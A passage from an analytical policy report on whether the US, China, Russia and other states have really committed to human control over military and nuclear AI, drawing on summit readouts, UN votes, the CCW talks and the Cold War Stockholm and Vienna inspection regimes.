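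The Chinese readout is more general. 杨 and 王 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), that Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The remark directly follows a passage about drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud. Rediff (2026) printed Xinhua's wording in English next to Bessent's without commenting on the difference.

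Xinhua attributes the sentence on human control to Xi alone. A separate paragraph of the readout covers what both sides agreed, and it lists only an action plan for a more stable relationship. Trump's part of the readout mentions cooperation on super intelligence in a list with farm products and energy. Xi's sentence is very close to what he said at the White House in September, and nothing in the Chinese summary indicates that in Shenzhen he accepted a new rule on military operations.

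VOA reported the following week that no other written statement had filled the gap. The announcement came from Bessent, who has no authority over the armed forces. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* explains that he leads the administration's relations with China. An order to American commanders would have to come from the president or the Pentagon.

The public evidence fits two explanations. Trump and Xi may have agreed on a military rule that Beijing chose to leave out of its summary. Or the Americans may have raised military decisions, Xi answered with his usual formula, and Bessent took that as agreement. The second seems somewhat more likely because in May and September Beijing accepted a more general version of what Washington had announced. Beijing may still confirm Bessent's account. In May it took five days to confirm the dialogue, but by 4 December,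 15 days after the Shenzhen meeting, it does not appear to have confirmed any agreement on military decisions.

### The declaration with Russia

Also on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on a joint "peace declaration". Chinese state media and the Kremlin published the text, but the White House had not released a document when Daily Sabah reported on it. The reverse happened with the AI agreement, which an American official announced but no Chinese document confirmed.

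The declaration committed the three powers to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable. It also addressed fuel supplies, UN reform and the immunity of state officials in international courts. Press accounts of the four-point text list these subjects but not AI. According to The Korea Times, Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

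Limits on nuclear weapons are much harder to agree on. China, which has more than 600 warheads, rejects three-way talks on reductions with the United States and Russia, which are each believed to have more than 5,000. Trump told Reuters that a joint agreement on limits would be very difficult for him as president. The three leaders could have repeated the Lima sentence without entering that dispute, because it does not limit warheads, but none of the accounts reports that they did.

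Russia's official documents suggest that it could accept such a sentence without changing much. Its nuclear doctrine, which Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but sets no rule for the software that might inform him.

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", in case a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. According to most accounts, once the leadership had activated it, a few duty officers in a bunker would gain the authority to launch if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the General Staff could no longer communicate. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service. Humans would still make the decision to launch, but those officers would be cut off from their superiors and would depend almost entirely on information from the system.

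Russia is equally flexible about conventional weapons. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it called human control an important limit on autonomous weapons. It said that an operator or a higher-level control system should be able to change how a weapon operates or switch it off. But it argued that each state should choose its own methods of control and that direct control is not the only option. The "higher-level control system" might be software, which would leave little for a human to do.

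### What each country's own rules require

American law already covers part of the Lima commitment. Under the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, it is US policy that AI must not undermine the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The act also protects the procedures for checking that an order is authentic. It therefore covers some of the "executing" steps that are in the 2022 paper but not in the Lima commitment, and it applies whatever China does.

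The US military nevertheless wants AI to help with nuclear decisions. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. The Lima statement allows such help because it covers only the final decision.

For other weapons, the main American rule has been Pentagon Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 edition requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person need not approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense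 can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

Bessent's broadest phrase, which would require human involvement in "any military decisions", would conflict with this directive. His narrowest phrase would add nothing, because American commanders already order major operations themselves. The agreement alone gives officers no reason to behave differently, but a change to the directive would be good evidence that the Trump administration meant the broader version.

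Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen summit. A military can buy many more drones and still have people approve their targets, so the announcement does not show bad faith. But if the new command gives its units more drones than its officers can supervise, a strict rule on human involvement will become harder to follow.

Congress could also turn the idea into law. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act and a second bill on preparing troops to work with AI. According to Frudd, the bills are meant to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the military adopts AI. Congress has passed neither. If the administration supported them, it would commit itself much more firmly than it did in an interview.

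China's stated policy sounds stricter than its definition of an unacceptable weapon. In its 2021 position paper on military AI, China said that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be able to stop them at any time. In a 2022 paper for the CCW expert group, it defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than its makers expected. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would not fit this definition.

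Chinese military plans also make human control harder to maintain. The country's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In its annual reports on China, the Pentagon says Beijing is adopting an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch its missiles before an enemy's arrived. Xi could still give the order himself, as the Lima statement requires, but he would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real. The United States keeps a similar option. China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot see which officials must review a new weapon or what they must check.

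### Convergence, or words that cost nothing

| Statement | Scope | Form | Who confirmed it | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022 | All steps critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Joint written paper | All three | Washington invited China and Russia to match it in 2024 |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Two readouts | Both governments | No published procedure |
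| Beijing, May 2026 | AI safety in general | Interview, then a Chinese press briefing | Both, though China confirmed only a dialogue | More talks in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | China: human control of AI. US: a dialogue and incident channel | Separate readouts | Both confirmed the dialogue | Details of the channel still missing in mid-November |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | US: military decisions, in three wordings. China: AI in general | Interview and a Chinese readout | Only the US, for the military part | None announced |
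| Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nuclear risks; no report of AI | Joint written declaration | China and Russia published it | A dialogue with no timetable |

These statements plausibly reflect real convergence. Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, yet senior officials in both administrations announced an agreement with Xi on human control. Xi has endorsed the principle at Lima, in Washington and in Shenzhen, which makes it awkward for a Chinese diplomat or general to oppose it openly. The subject has also expanded, at least in the American account, from nuclear weapons to major military operations.

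The two governments are also building some institutions to accompany their statements. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the start of this institution-building one of the May summit's "profound yet less eye-catching achievements". Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but she told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

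Sceptics can reply that the leaders have described the agreements as changing very little. Sullivan said neither country was about to automate nuclear launches, and Trump wanted to leave AI where it was. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. McGuire thinks the September summit's limited results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

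The administration also had a political reason to make the November agreement sound important. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and The Korea Times judged that his Asian trip produced few tangible victories. The Straits Times reported that Bessent presented the agreement as one of the trip's major achievements.

The language has also become less demanding as its scope has grown. The 2022 paper required human control over every critical step in one kind of decision, while the Lima statement required it over only the decision itself. Bessent's version covers far more of warfare but requires only that a human be "involved". Governments might choose such wording to promise more without doing more, but cautious rivals might also choose it so that they can agree on a broad principle first and define it later.

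Much of the disagreement disappears if nuclear and conventional decisions are considered separately. On nuclear launch, the United States and China have converged, which took almost no concession because both already wanted to keep the decision in human hands. On conventional operations, the only evidence of convergence is one American official's account, and neither the Pentagon's directive nor China's definition of unacceptable weapons rules out letting machines choose targets.

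Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, and their governments still have to write the action plan they announced in Shenzhen. Both are chances to settle what the two leaders agreed. If neither produces a statement on military decisions, the simplest explanation will be that Xi agreed to less than Bessent announced.

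## How states have voted and signed in international forums

Governments voting at the United Nations take a public position on a written text, so their votes are easier to interpret than Xi's position in Shenzhen, where outsiders can only guess what he accepted. The General Assembly has 193 members, each with one vote and no veto. Its First Committee, in which every member sits, votes on disarmament drafts in October and November, and the full Assembly votes on the same drafts in December. These resolutions create no legal duty, so a yes vote commits a government to about as little as signing a small declaration does.

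Delegations can ask for separate votes on single paragraphs, and they can explain their votes. The explanations are often more informative than the totals, which depend partly on which states are present. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that 161 states voted for that year's committee resolution on autonomous weapons. Its *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports 156 votes in favour a year later. Eight fewer states voted the second time, so the lower count does not necessarily mean that support fell. When the full Assembly took up the 2025 text a few weeks later, 164 states voted for it.

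### The demand for human control of nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command and control by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are gone. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that start a launch decision by themselves.

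Unlike the Lima sentence, the resolution covers early warning as well as the decision to launch. It does not define human control or provide for inspections. When Mexico introduced the draft, its delegate stressed that it created no new mechanism and would cost the UN nothing (automatic transcript, United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)).

Nine states voted against the resolution: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained. All nine countries that have nuclear weapons therefore voted against or abstained, and all 118 yes votes came from states with no nuclear command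 system of their own to keep under human control.

The vote is good evidence of what most non-nuclear states want from the nuclear powers, but poor evidence of what the nuclear powers think about human control. The demand for human control passed only as part of the whole resolution, without a separate vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists separate votes on only two paragraphs, one describing the technical weaknesses of AI and the other putting the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

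### Why governments that had promised human control voted no

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Four of them voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

France explained the Western votes, speaking also for Britain and the United States. Its delegate said the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The next sentence of France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) repeats the three governments' 2022 promise of human control. The Trump administration, which represented the United States by October 2025, thus reaffirmed a Biden-era promise while explaining why it would not support a resolution on the same subject.

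The complaint about AI's benefits can't be the whole explanation, because other governments made the same complaint and voted differently. Australia's delegate wanted more balance and voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, although its delegate thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Mexico had included a paragraph on AI's opportunities, but it was about using AI for disarmament rather than in command systems.

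RSIS gives a more convincing reason, which is that even a non-binding resolution can create expectations about behaviour, and the nuclear powers wanted to guard against that. France's statement supports this reading, since in it the three governments also reject any argument that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes to customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because most states follow them and regard them as law. A government with that worry has reason to vote against an Assembly text even when it already does what the text asks. If it makes its own promise instead, it can choose the wording and change it later.

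Russia gave different reasons. Its delegate called the initiative "clearly premature". He said that states have no shared understanding of what AI or human control means, so any commitment would be open to "varied interpretations". He also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The point about definitions is fair, and Jiang makes much the same criticism of the US-Chinese statements. But Russia has argued elsewhere that each state should choose its own methods of control, so it may not be eager to agree on a definition.

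China abstained, although it had perhaps the best reason to vote yes, since the resolution approvingly quotes the promise China made at Lima. RSIS describes China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. China's statement the same week on a Japanese disarmament resolution may help explain the abstention. Its delegate objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard and said that each country should decide for itself what to disclose. The same objection would apply to a request to publish doctrine on AI in command systems.

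Mexico had softened its draft to win broader support. Egypt voted yes, but its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back". Pakistan abstained and complained that the text overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them.

In their explanations, none of the governments in Washington, London, Paris or Moscow defended letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The disagreement was mostly about who may ask the nuclear powers for a promise and what they would have to publish afterwards. This complicates the earlier point from signalling theory that refusing to sign is more informative than signing. A refusal reveals something about a government's plans only if the government objects to the promise itself, and three of the governments that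 refused repeated the promise as they did so.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

The United States changed its vote on the Assembly's broader resolution on military AI, while the text stayed fairly mild. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the first version in 2024. It encouraged voluntary cooperation and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views on subjects other than autonomous weapons. The committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against and 6 abstentions (the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*).

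The 2025 resolution mainly added a proposal for three days of informal talks in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It said the resolution risked leading to centralised control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters".

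Three days of talks would not have constrained any state, so the better explanation for the switch is a new government in Washington with a low opinion of the UN. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, report that the United States demanded votes that autumn on texts that states had previously adopted without one. It was also the only country to vote against the annual resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty. AP (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay opposed a UN scientific panel on AI in February 2026. Given this pattern, the US switch to a no vote is weak evidence of its views on human control.

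The American delegation also said that it welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN. Ten months later, Washington announced its AI dialogue with Beijing, which partly supports that claim. The Geneva talks went ahead from 15 to 17 June 2026 without American support. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls them the first of their kind under UN auspices.

Even the states that opposed the 2025 text objected to only parts of it. Reaching Critical Will lists separate Assembly votes on 14 of the text's paragraphs. Three received no votes against, and the other 11 received at most four each.

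Russia's objection to the nuclear command resolution concerned timing and definitions, but on autonomous weapons its delegate defended the weapons themselves. He told the First Committee in 2023 that they can be more effective than a human operator and can reduce errors, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). He opposed both a treaty and a moratorium, and said that existing international law already applies to these weapons and needs no adapting. A year later Russia voted against ten paragraphs of the next resolution on autonomous weapons and abstained on every other paragraph that came to a separate vote (Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024)).

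The 2025 resolution asked the Geneva expert group to finish the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed a text calling for negotiations outright. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026), the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

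| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | For or absent | Against |
| Nuclear command, Assembly, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI, Assembly, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For or absent | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
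| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | Against | Did not oppose | Against |

China did not vote against any of these texts. Abstaining lets it avoid both a commitment and the embarrassment of opposing human control, so its record is consistent with either sincere sympathy or caution. The table also shows that the United States and Russia both voted against all four texts from 2025 and 2026. They had different reasons, so their matching votes are not evidence of a shared policy.

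### The summits and the American declaration

States can also sign texts outside the UN, such as summit declarations. A government that dislikes one can leave its name off instead of voting no, and it often gives no explanation, so a missing signature is even harder to interpret than an abstention.

In 2023 the United States wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. The signatories promise to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly, and train operators not to trust them too much. They also promise safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

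Much of this resembled what the Pentagon already required of itself under Directive 3000.09, so the United States gave up little by signing. The declaration may have meant more change for countries that had no such policy. It is weak evidence about adversaries because most of the prominent signatories were American allies. The first US draft, in February 2023, also included the promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version in November left it out.

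The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, called REAIM. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed modest non-binding texts at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, says that China endorsed neither, although press reports at the time listed it as a signatory at The Hague. If those reports are right, China accepted a general call for responsible use in 2023 but declined the more detailed text in Seoul.

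The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The signatories accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

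Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the summit process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more specific policies. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument about depth, since fewer states signed as the text became more demanding. But several delegates attributed the drop to uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe, which made some countries reluctant to sign any joint agreement. The text and the politics changed together, so the drop alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

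The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over such limits, but the Netherlands still signed. Ukraine also signed, while fighting a war in which both sides depend heavily on drones. Its signature suggests either that a state under attack can accept human responsibility for its weapons or that the principles would not hinder it.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

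The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects. Russia and the United States can lose a General Assembly vote by 150 votes or more, but either can block a text alone at the Convention's meetings in Geneva. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to offer something that both will tolerate.

Before the parties' review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. About 100 countries had backed regulation, Africanews reports, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate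 Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

Russia also slowed the conference down. Its procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and delegates reached a compromise only after negotiating past four in the morning on 21 November (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). Procedural disputes also kept the parties from reviewing how well states were carrying out the convention's existing rules, one of the conference's normal tasks.

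Under the compromise, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend what legal form it should take. One option is a binding protocol, which would add a new set of rules to the convention. Governments can take "elaborate" to mean either drafting a treaty or holding further discussions, depending on whether they want a treaty.

Reactions to the result were split. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). After more than ten years of discussions, the experts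 now have a deadline for producing an instrument, so the "dead end" in Deen's headline is too strong. But the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, and neither Russia nor the United States has promised to accept what the group recommends.

In October, the United States, Russia and Israel voted against a call to negotiate on autonomous weapons. In November, all three joined a consensus decision on the same subject, after "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the legal form was left open. These changes give a rough idea of what it takes to include the main military powers. The three states agreed to keep talking, but not that a human must approve a strike.

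### Large majorities or small texts

Supporters of human control can therefore try to build a large majority without the main military powers, or settle for a narrower text that those powers will accept.

A large majority can keep pressure on governments that would rather say nothing. Australia's delegate described the nuclear command resolution as a "demand signal" for human control and for openness about doctrine. The three Western nuclear powers responded by publicly restating their 2022 promise, which the Trump administration might not otherwise have done. A majority can also negotiate outside a blocked forum. States frustrated with the Geneva process negotiated the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines elsewhere, without the United States, Russia or China, and most countries joined it.

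The landmine treaty also shows how such a norm can weaken. Bjertén and Varella report that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had begun to withdraw by late 2025, several of them citing defence needs and the threat from Russia, while Ukraine had claimed to suspend its obligations. These countries had given up mines when they felt fairly safe. They could also say that the treaty restrained only them, since Russia, their most likely opponent, had never joined.

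The best argument for a small declaration is that it includes the governments whose conduct matters. The Lima statement is a single sentence between two countries, but those countries could destroy each other with nuclear weapons, and none of the 118 states that voted for Mexico's resolution has any. Two governments can also follow a statement with a hotline or regular meetings more easily than 193 can. But they write the text themselves and tend to choose wording that changes little.

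Whether an agreement among a few states or a broader one is better depends on how many states could do the damage. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so an agreement among a few of them covers most of the danger of an automated launch. Dozens of countries can build or buy a drone that picks its own targets, and a US-Chinese promise would leave most of them free to use it. For these drones, the slower effort to bring in as many states as possible makes more sense, even if the first text is weak. For major military operations between the United States and China, a vote by other states would add little to what the two governments are willing to write down.

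Small declarations and large Assembly majorities can also reinforce each other. Mexico quoted the Lima sentence in its resolution and used it to urge other countries to make similar declarations. Assembly members could go further and request a separate vote on the paragraph that demands human control. The nuclear powers could still vote no, but they would have to justify that vote without citing objections to the rest of the text.

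## What European institutions have done and could do

European governments have helped turn a small declaration between adversaries into an agreement with inspections. In 1975 they and the superpowers agreed to give voluntary advance notice of large military exercises. By 1986 notice was compulsory, and each side could send inspectors to check the other's compliance. Russia ignored this system in the weeks before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which shows how little such measures can do against a government that has decided to attack.

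### From voluntary notice to inspection

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) opened in 1973 with 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and almost every other European country. In the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), they agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The act had no legal force. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), the notice requirement covered Soviet territory only within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

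The Helsinki Final Act gave states no right to inspect each other's exercises, and this weakness soon became obvious. In September 1981 the Soviet Union announced a large exercise near Poland, where the Solidarity trade union was challenging the communist government, but did not say how many troops would be involved. About 100,000 took part. Washington complained that Moscow had broken its promise, but had no right under the act to send inspectors.

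New talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles. Kosaka, in *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, describes Stockholm as the only East-West arms talks that survived. For eighteen months the delegations argued about whether to adopt principles or procedures. The Soviet side wanted a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty renouncing force and a freeze on military spending. NATO governments wanted advance notice, observers and inspections.

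In April 1984 Western European ministers backed a trade in which the West would discuss renouncing force if the East accepted concrete measures. Both sides eventually negotiated on that basis. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator, described the result at a Washington hearing of the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). He said Western diplomats had filled the section on force with their own language about human rights and terrorism, and the Soviet side had lost interest in it. He had "great skepticism" about such generalities and expected to hold the Soviet Union only to the specific requirements.

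The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) allowed a state that doubted another's compliance to demand an inspection of a particular area. The other state had 24 hours to reply and 36 hours to let the inspectors into the country. Up to four inspectors could then spend 48 hours examining the area from the ground, the air or both, and their report went to every participating government. The host could dispute the reasons for a request, but the dispute could not delay the inspection.

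Moscow limited its concessions. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and inspectors could not enter military installations, vehicles, ships or aircraft. The West wanted inspectors to fly in planes from neutral countries but had to settle for planes from the country under inspection. Two days before the conference was due to end, The New York Times had reported that Washington was prepared to give way, and Barry told the hearing that the leak had an immediate effect on the other side. The Soviet Union also refused to identify the divisions taking part in its exercises, though Western governments had voluntarily identified theirs since 1975.

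The participating states went further in the Vienna Document, which they first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding | Politically binding |
| Advance notice | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days, from 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Foreign observers | Optional | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops |
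| Very large exercises | No limit | Over 40,000 troops only with a year's notice, over 75,000 only with two years' | Similar limits |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country | The same, plus visits to bases |
| Questions about unusual activity | None | A right to "timely clarification" | Reply within 48 hours, then meetings |

These thresholds could be a model for a better text on human control. Helsinki and Stockholm both specified a number of troops, and Stockholm added a number of tanks, rather than leaving each government to decide which exercises were "major".

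### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the change to Mikhail Gorbachev, his new foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, Oleg Grinevsky, who worked together to overcome opposition from the KGB and the armed forces. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not decisive, though it might have been expected to discredit Soviet secrecy.

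Kosaka describes a Politburo meeting on 26 June 1986 to which Gorbachev, very unusually, invited Grinevsky. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, opposed inspection, but Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. At the end of August, Akhromeyev went to Stockholm to announce that Moscow was ready to accept inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. His appearance gave other governments some reason to think the Soviet army would obey. By contrast, no American or Chinese commander has publicly endorsed the Trump-Xi agreement on military AI.

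Western European governments prepared a compromise while US-Soviet relations were stalled. In June 1986 British and West German officials drafted a package that raised NATO's proposed threshold for notice from 6,000 troops to 10,000. The German draft also dropped the exchange of military information and replaced inspection with better access for observers. The drafters underestimated what Moscow would accept, but their package broke the deadlock on other points.

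The conference also had a clear mandate and a deadline. In 1983 all 35 governments had agreed that any new measures must be verifiable and that the talks would end on 19 September 1986. Delegates needed three more days, so they stopped the conference clock.

NATO's proposals had been available for more than two years before Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. These drafts made a quick agreement possible once he did, but there is little sign that they changed his mind. A good text on human control might likewise not be agreed until leaders are willing to overrule their own generals.

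### What happened before the invasion of Ukraine

The CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1995 and now has 57 participating states. Under the Vienna Document, any of them can ask another to explain unusual and militarily significant troop movements.

Ukraine used this right on 11 February 2022, when Russia had about 130,000 troops near Ukraine's borders, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Seeks Urgent Russia-OSCE Meeting Over Troop Buildup* (2022). Ukraine asked Russia to state the purpose, exact location and end date of its military activity, and the units and equipment involved, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*. Russia missed the 48-hour deadline. It later sent a letter, which Ukraine's foreign ministry rejected as late and without substance, according to the Ukrainian public broadcaster Suspilne.

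Ukraine then called a meeting for 15 February. A Russian official told the state news agency TASS that Russia would not attend, and that the troops were on regular combat training and this did not require notice. Russia also said that it would not attend a joint meeting of two OSCE bodies and objected to them adopting any decisions there. The joint meeting took place on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded Ukraine. The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records that it lasted just over two hours.

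In the same week, the OSCE (2022) noted a meeting that Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had requested under the Vienna Document because they were worried about Russian troops exercising in Belarus. Belarusian officials said the troops would leave when the exercise ended on 20 February. That day Belarus announced they would stay, and some later advanced on Kyiv from its territory.

Russia's argument about training relied on a gap in the Vienna Document. The document applies its notice threshold to each exercise separately, so a government can avoid giving notice by describing a large deployment as several smaller exercises. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a joint exercise, just below the number that would have made observers compulsory, and Western governments believed the true figure was much higher. Exercises held without warning to the troops involved are also exempt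 from advance notice. Russia still had to answer Ukraine's question on time.

By the time Russia announced its halt to information exchange in 2023, a year into the war, the exchanges could hardly have reassured anyone.

Defenders reply that such measures can warn of aggression but were never meant to stop it. The Stockholm text partly supports them, since its stated purpose is to reduce the dangers of armed conflict and of misunderstanding. Lundin, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, also argues that with so few inspections, their main value was in building confidence that each state intended to comply, more than in protecting against surprise attack. But supporters claimed more at the time. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed a lower risk of surprise attack among the agreement's benefits, and Barry said that it could inhibit the use of military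 force for political intimidation. In the agreement, states also promised to refrain from "invasion of or attack on" another participating state.

Even as a warning, the Vienna Document added little in 2022. Satellites had already photographed the troops, and American officials had been predicting an invasion for weeks. Russia's refusal to explain itself was some evidence of bad intentions, but Russia had also refused to attend a similar meeting in April 2021, and that build-up did not lead to an invasion. Ukraine's requests did make it harder for Russia to claim that nobody had given it a chance to explain. If a government refused to answer questions about its targeting software, its neighbours would have even less evidence to judge by.

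### What European rules cover now

The EU's AI Act of 2024, the most detailed European law on AI, excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules for high-risk civilian systems are still a useful model because they spell out what human oversight involves. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For some kinds of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The United States and China have published nothing this specific about what human control requires.

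The Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence, which the Council's founding statute also excludes from its remit. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022, so it would also be a poor place to negotiate with Moscow.

In 2021, NATO members adopted six principles for the responsible use of military AI, including lawfulness, accountability and traceability. Another principle, "governability", includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles apply only to the allies' own forces, and there is no inspection system. In 2025, NATO also bought an AI-based system for its commanders from the American company Palantir, so its officers now have to decide how far to trust a machine's analysis. That experience could help with drafting a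 declaration, but Russia would be unlikely to accept a text with NATO's name on it.

In February 2025, France launched a declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems at an AI summit in Paris. About two dozen governments, mostly European, signed it. They affirmed that people cannot hand responsibility for the use of force to machines. The United States, China and Russia did not sign, and the declaration has no means of checking compliance. It shows that many European governments can agree on the principle, as their votes at the UN had already suggested.

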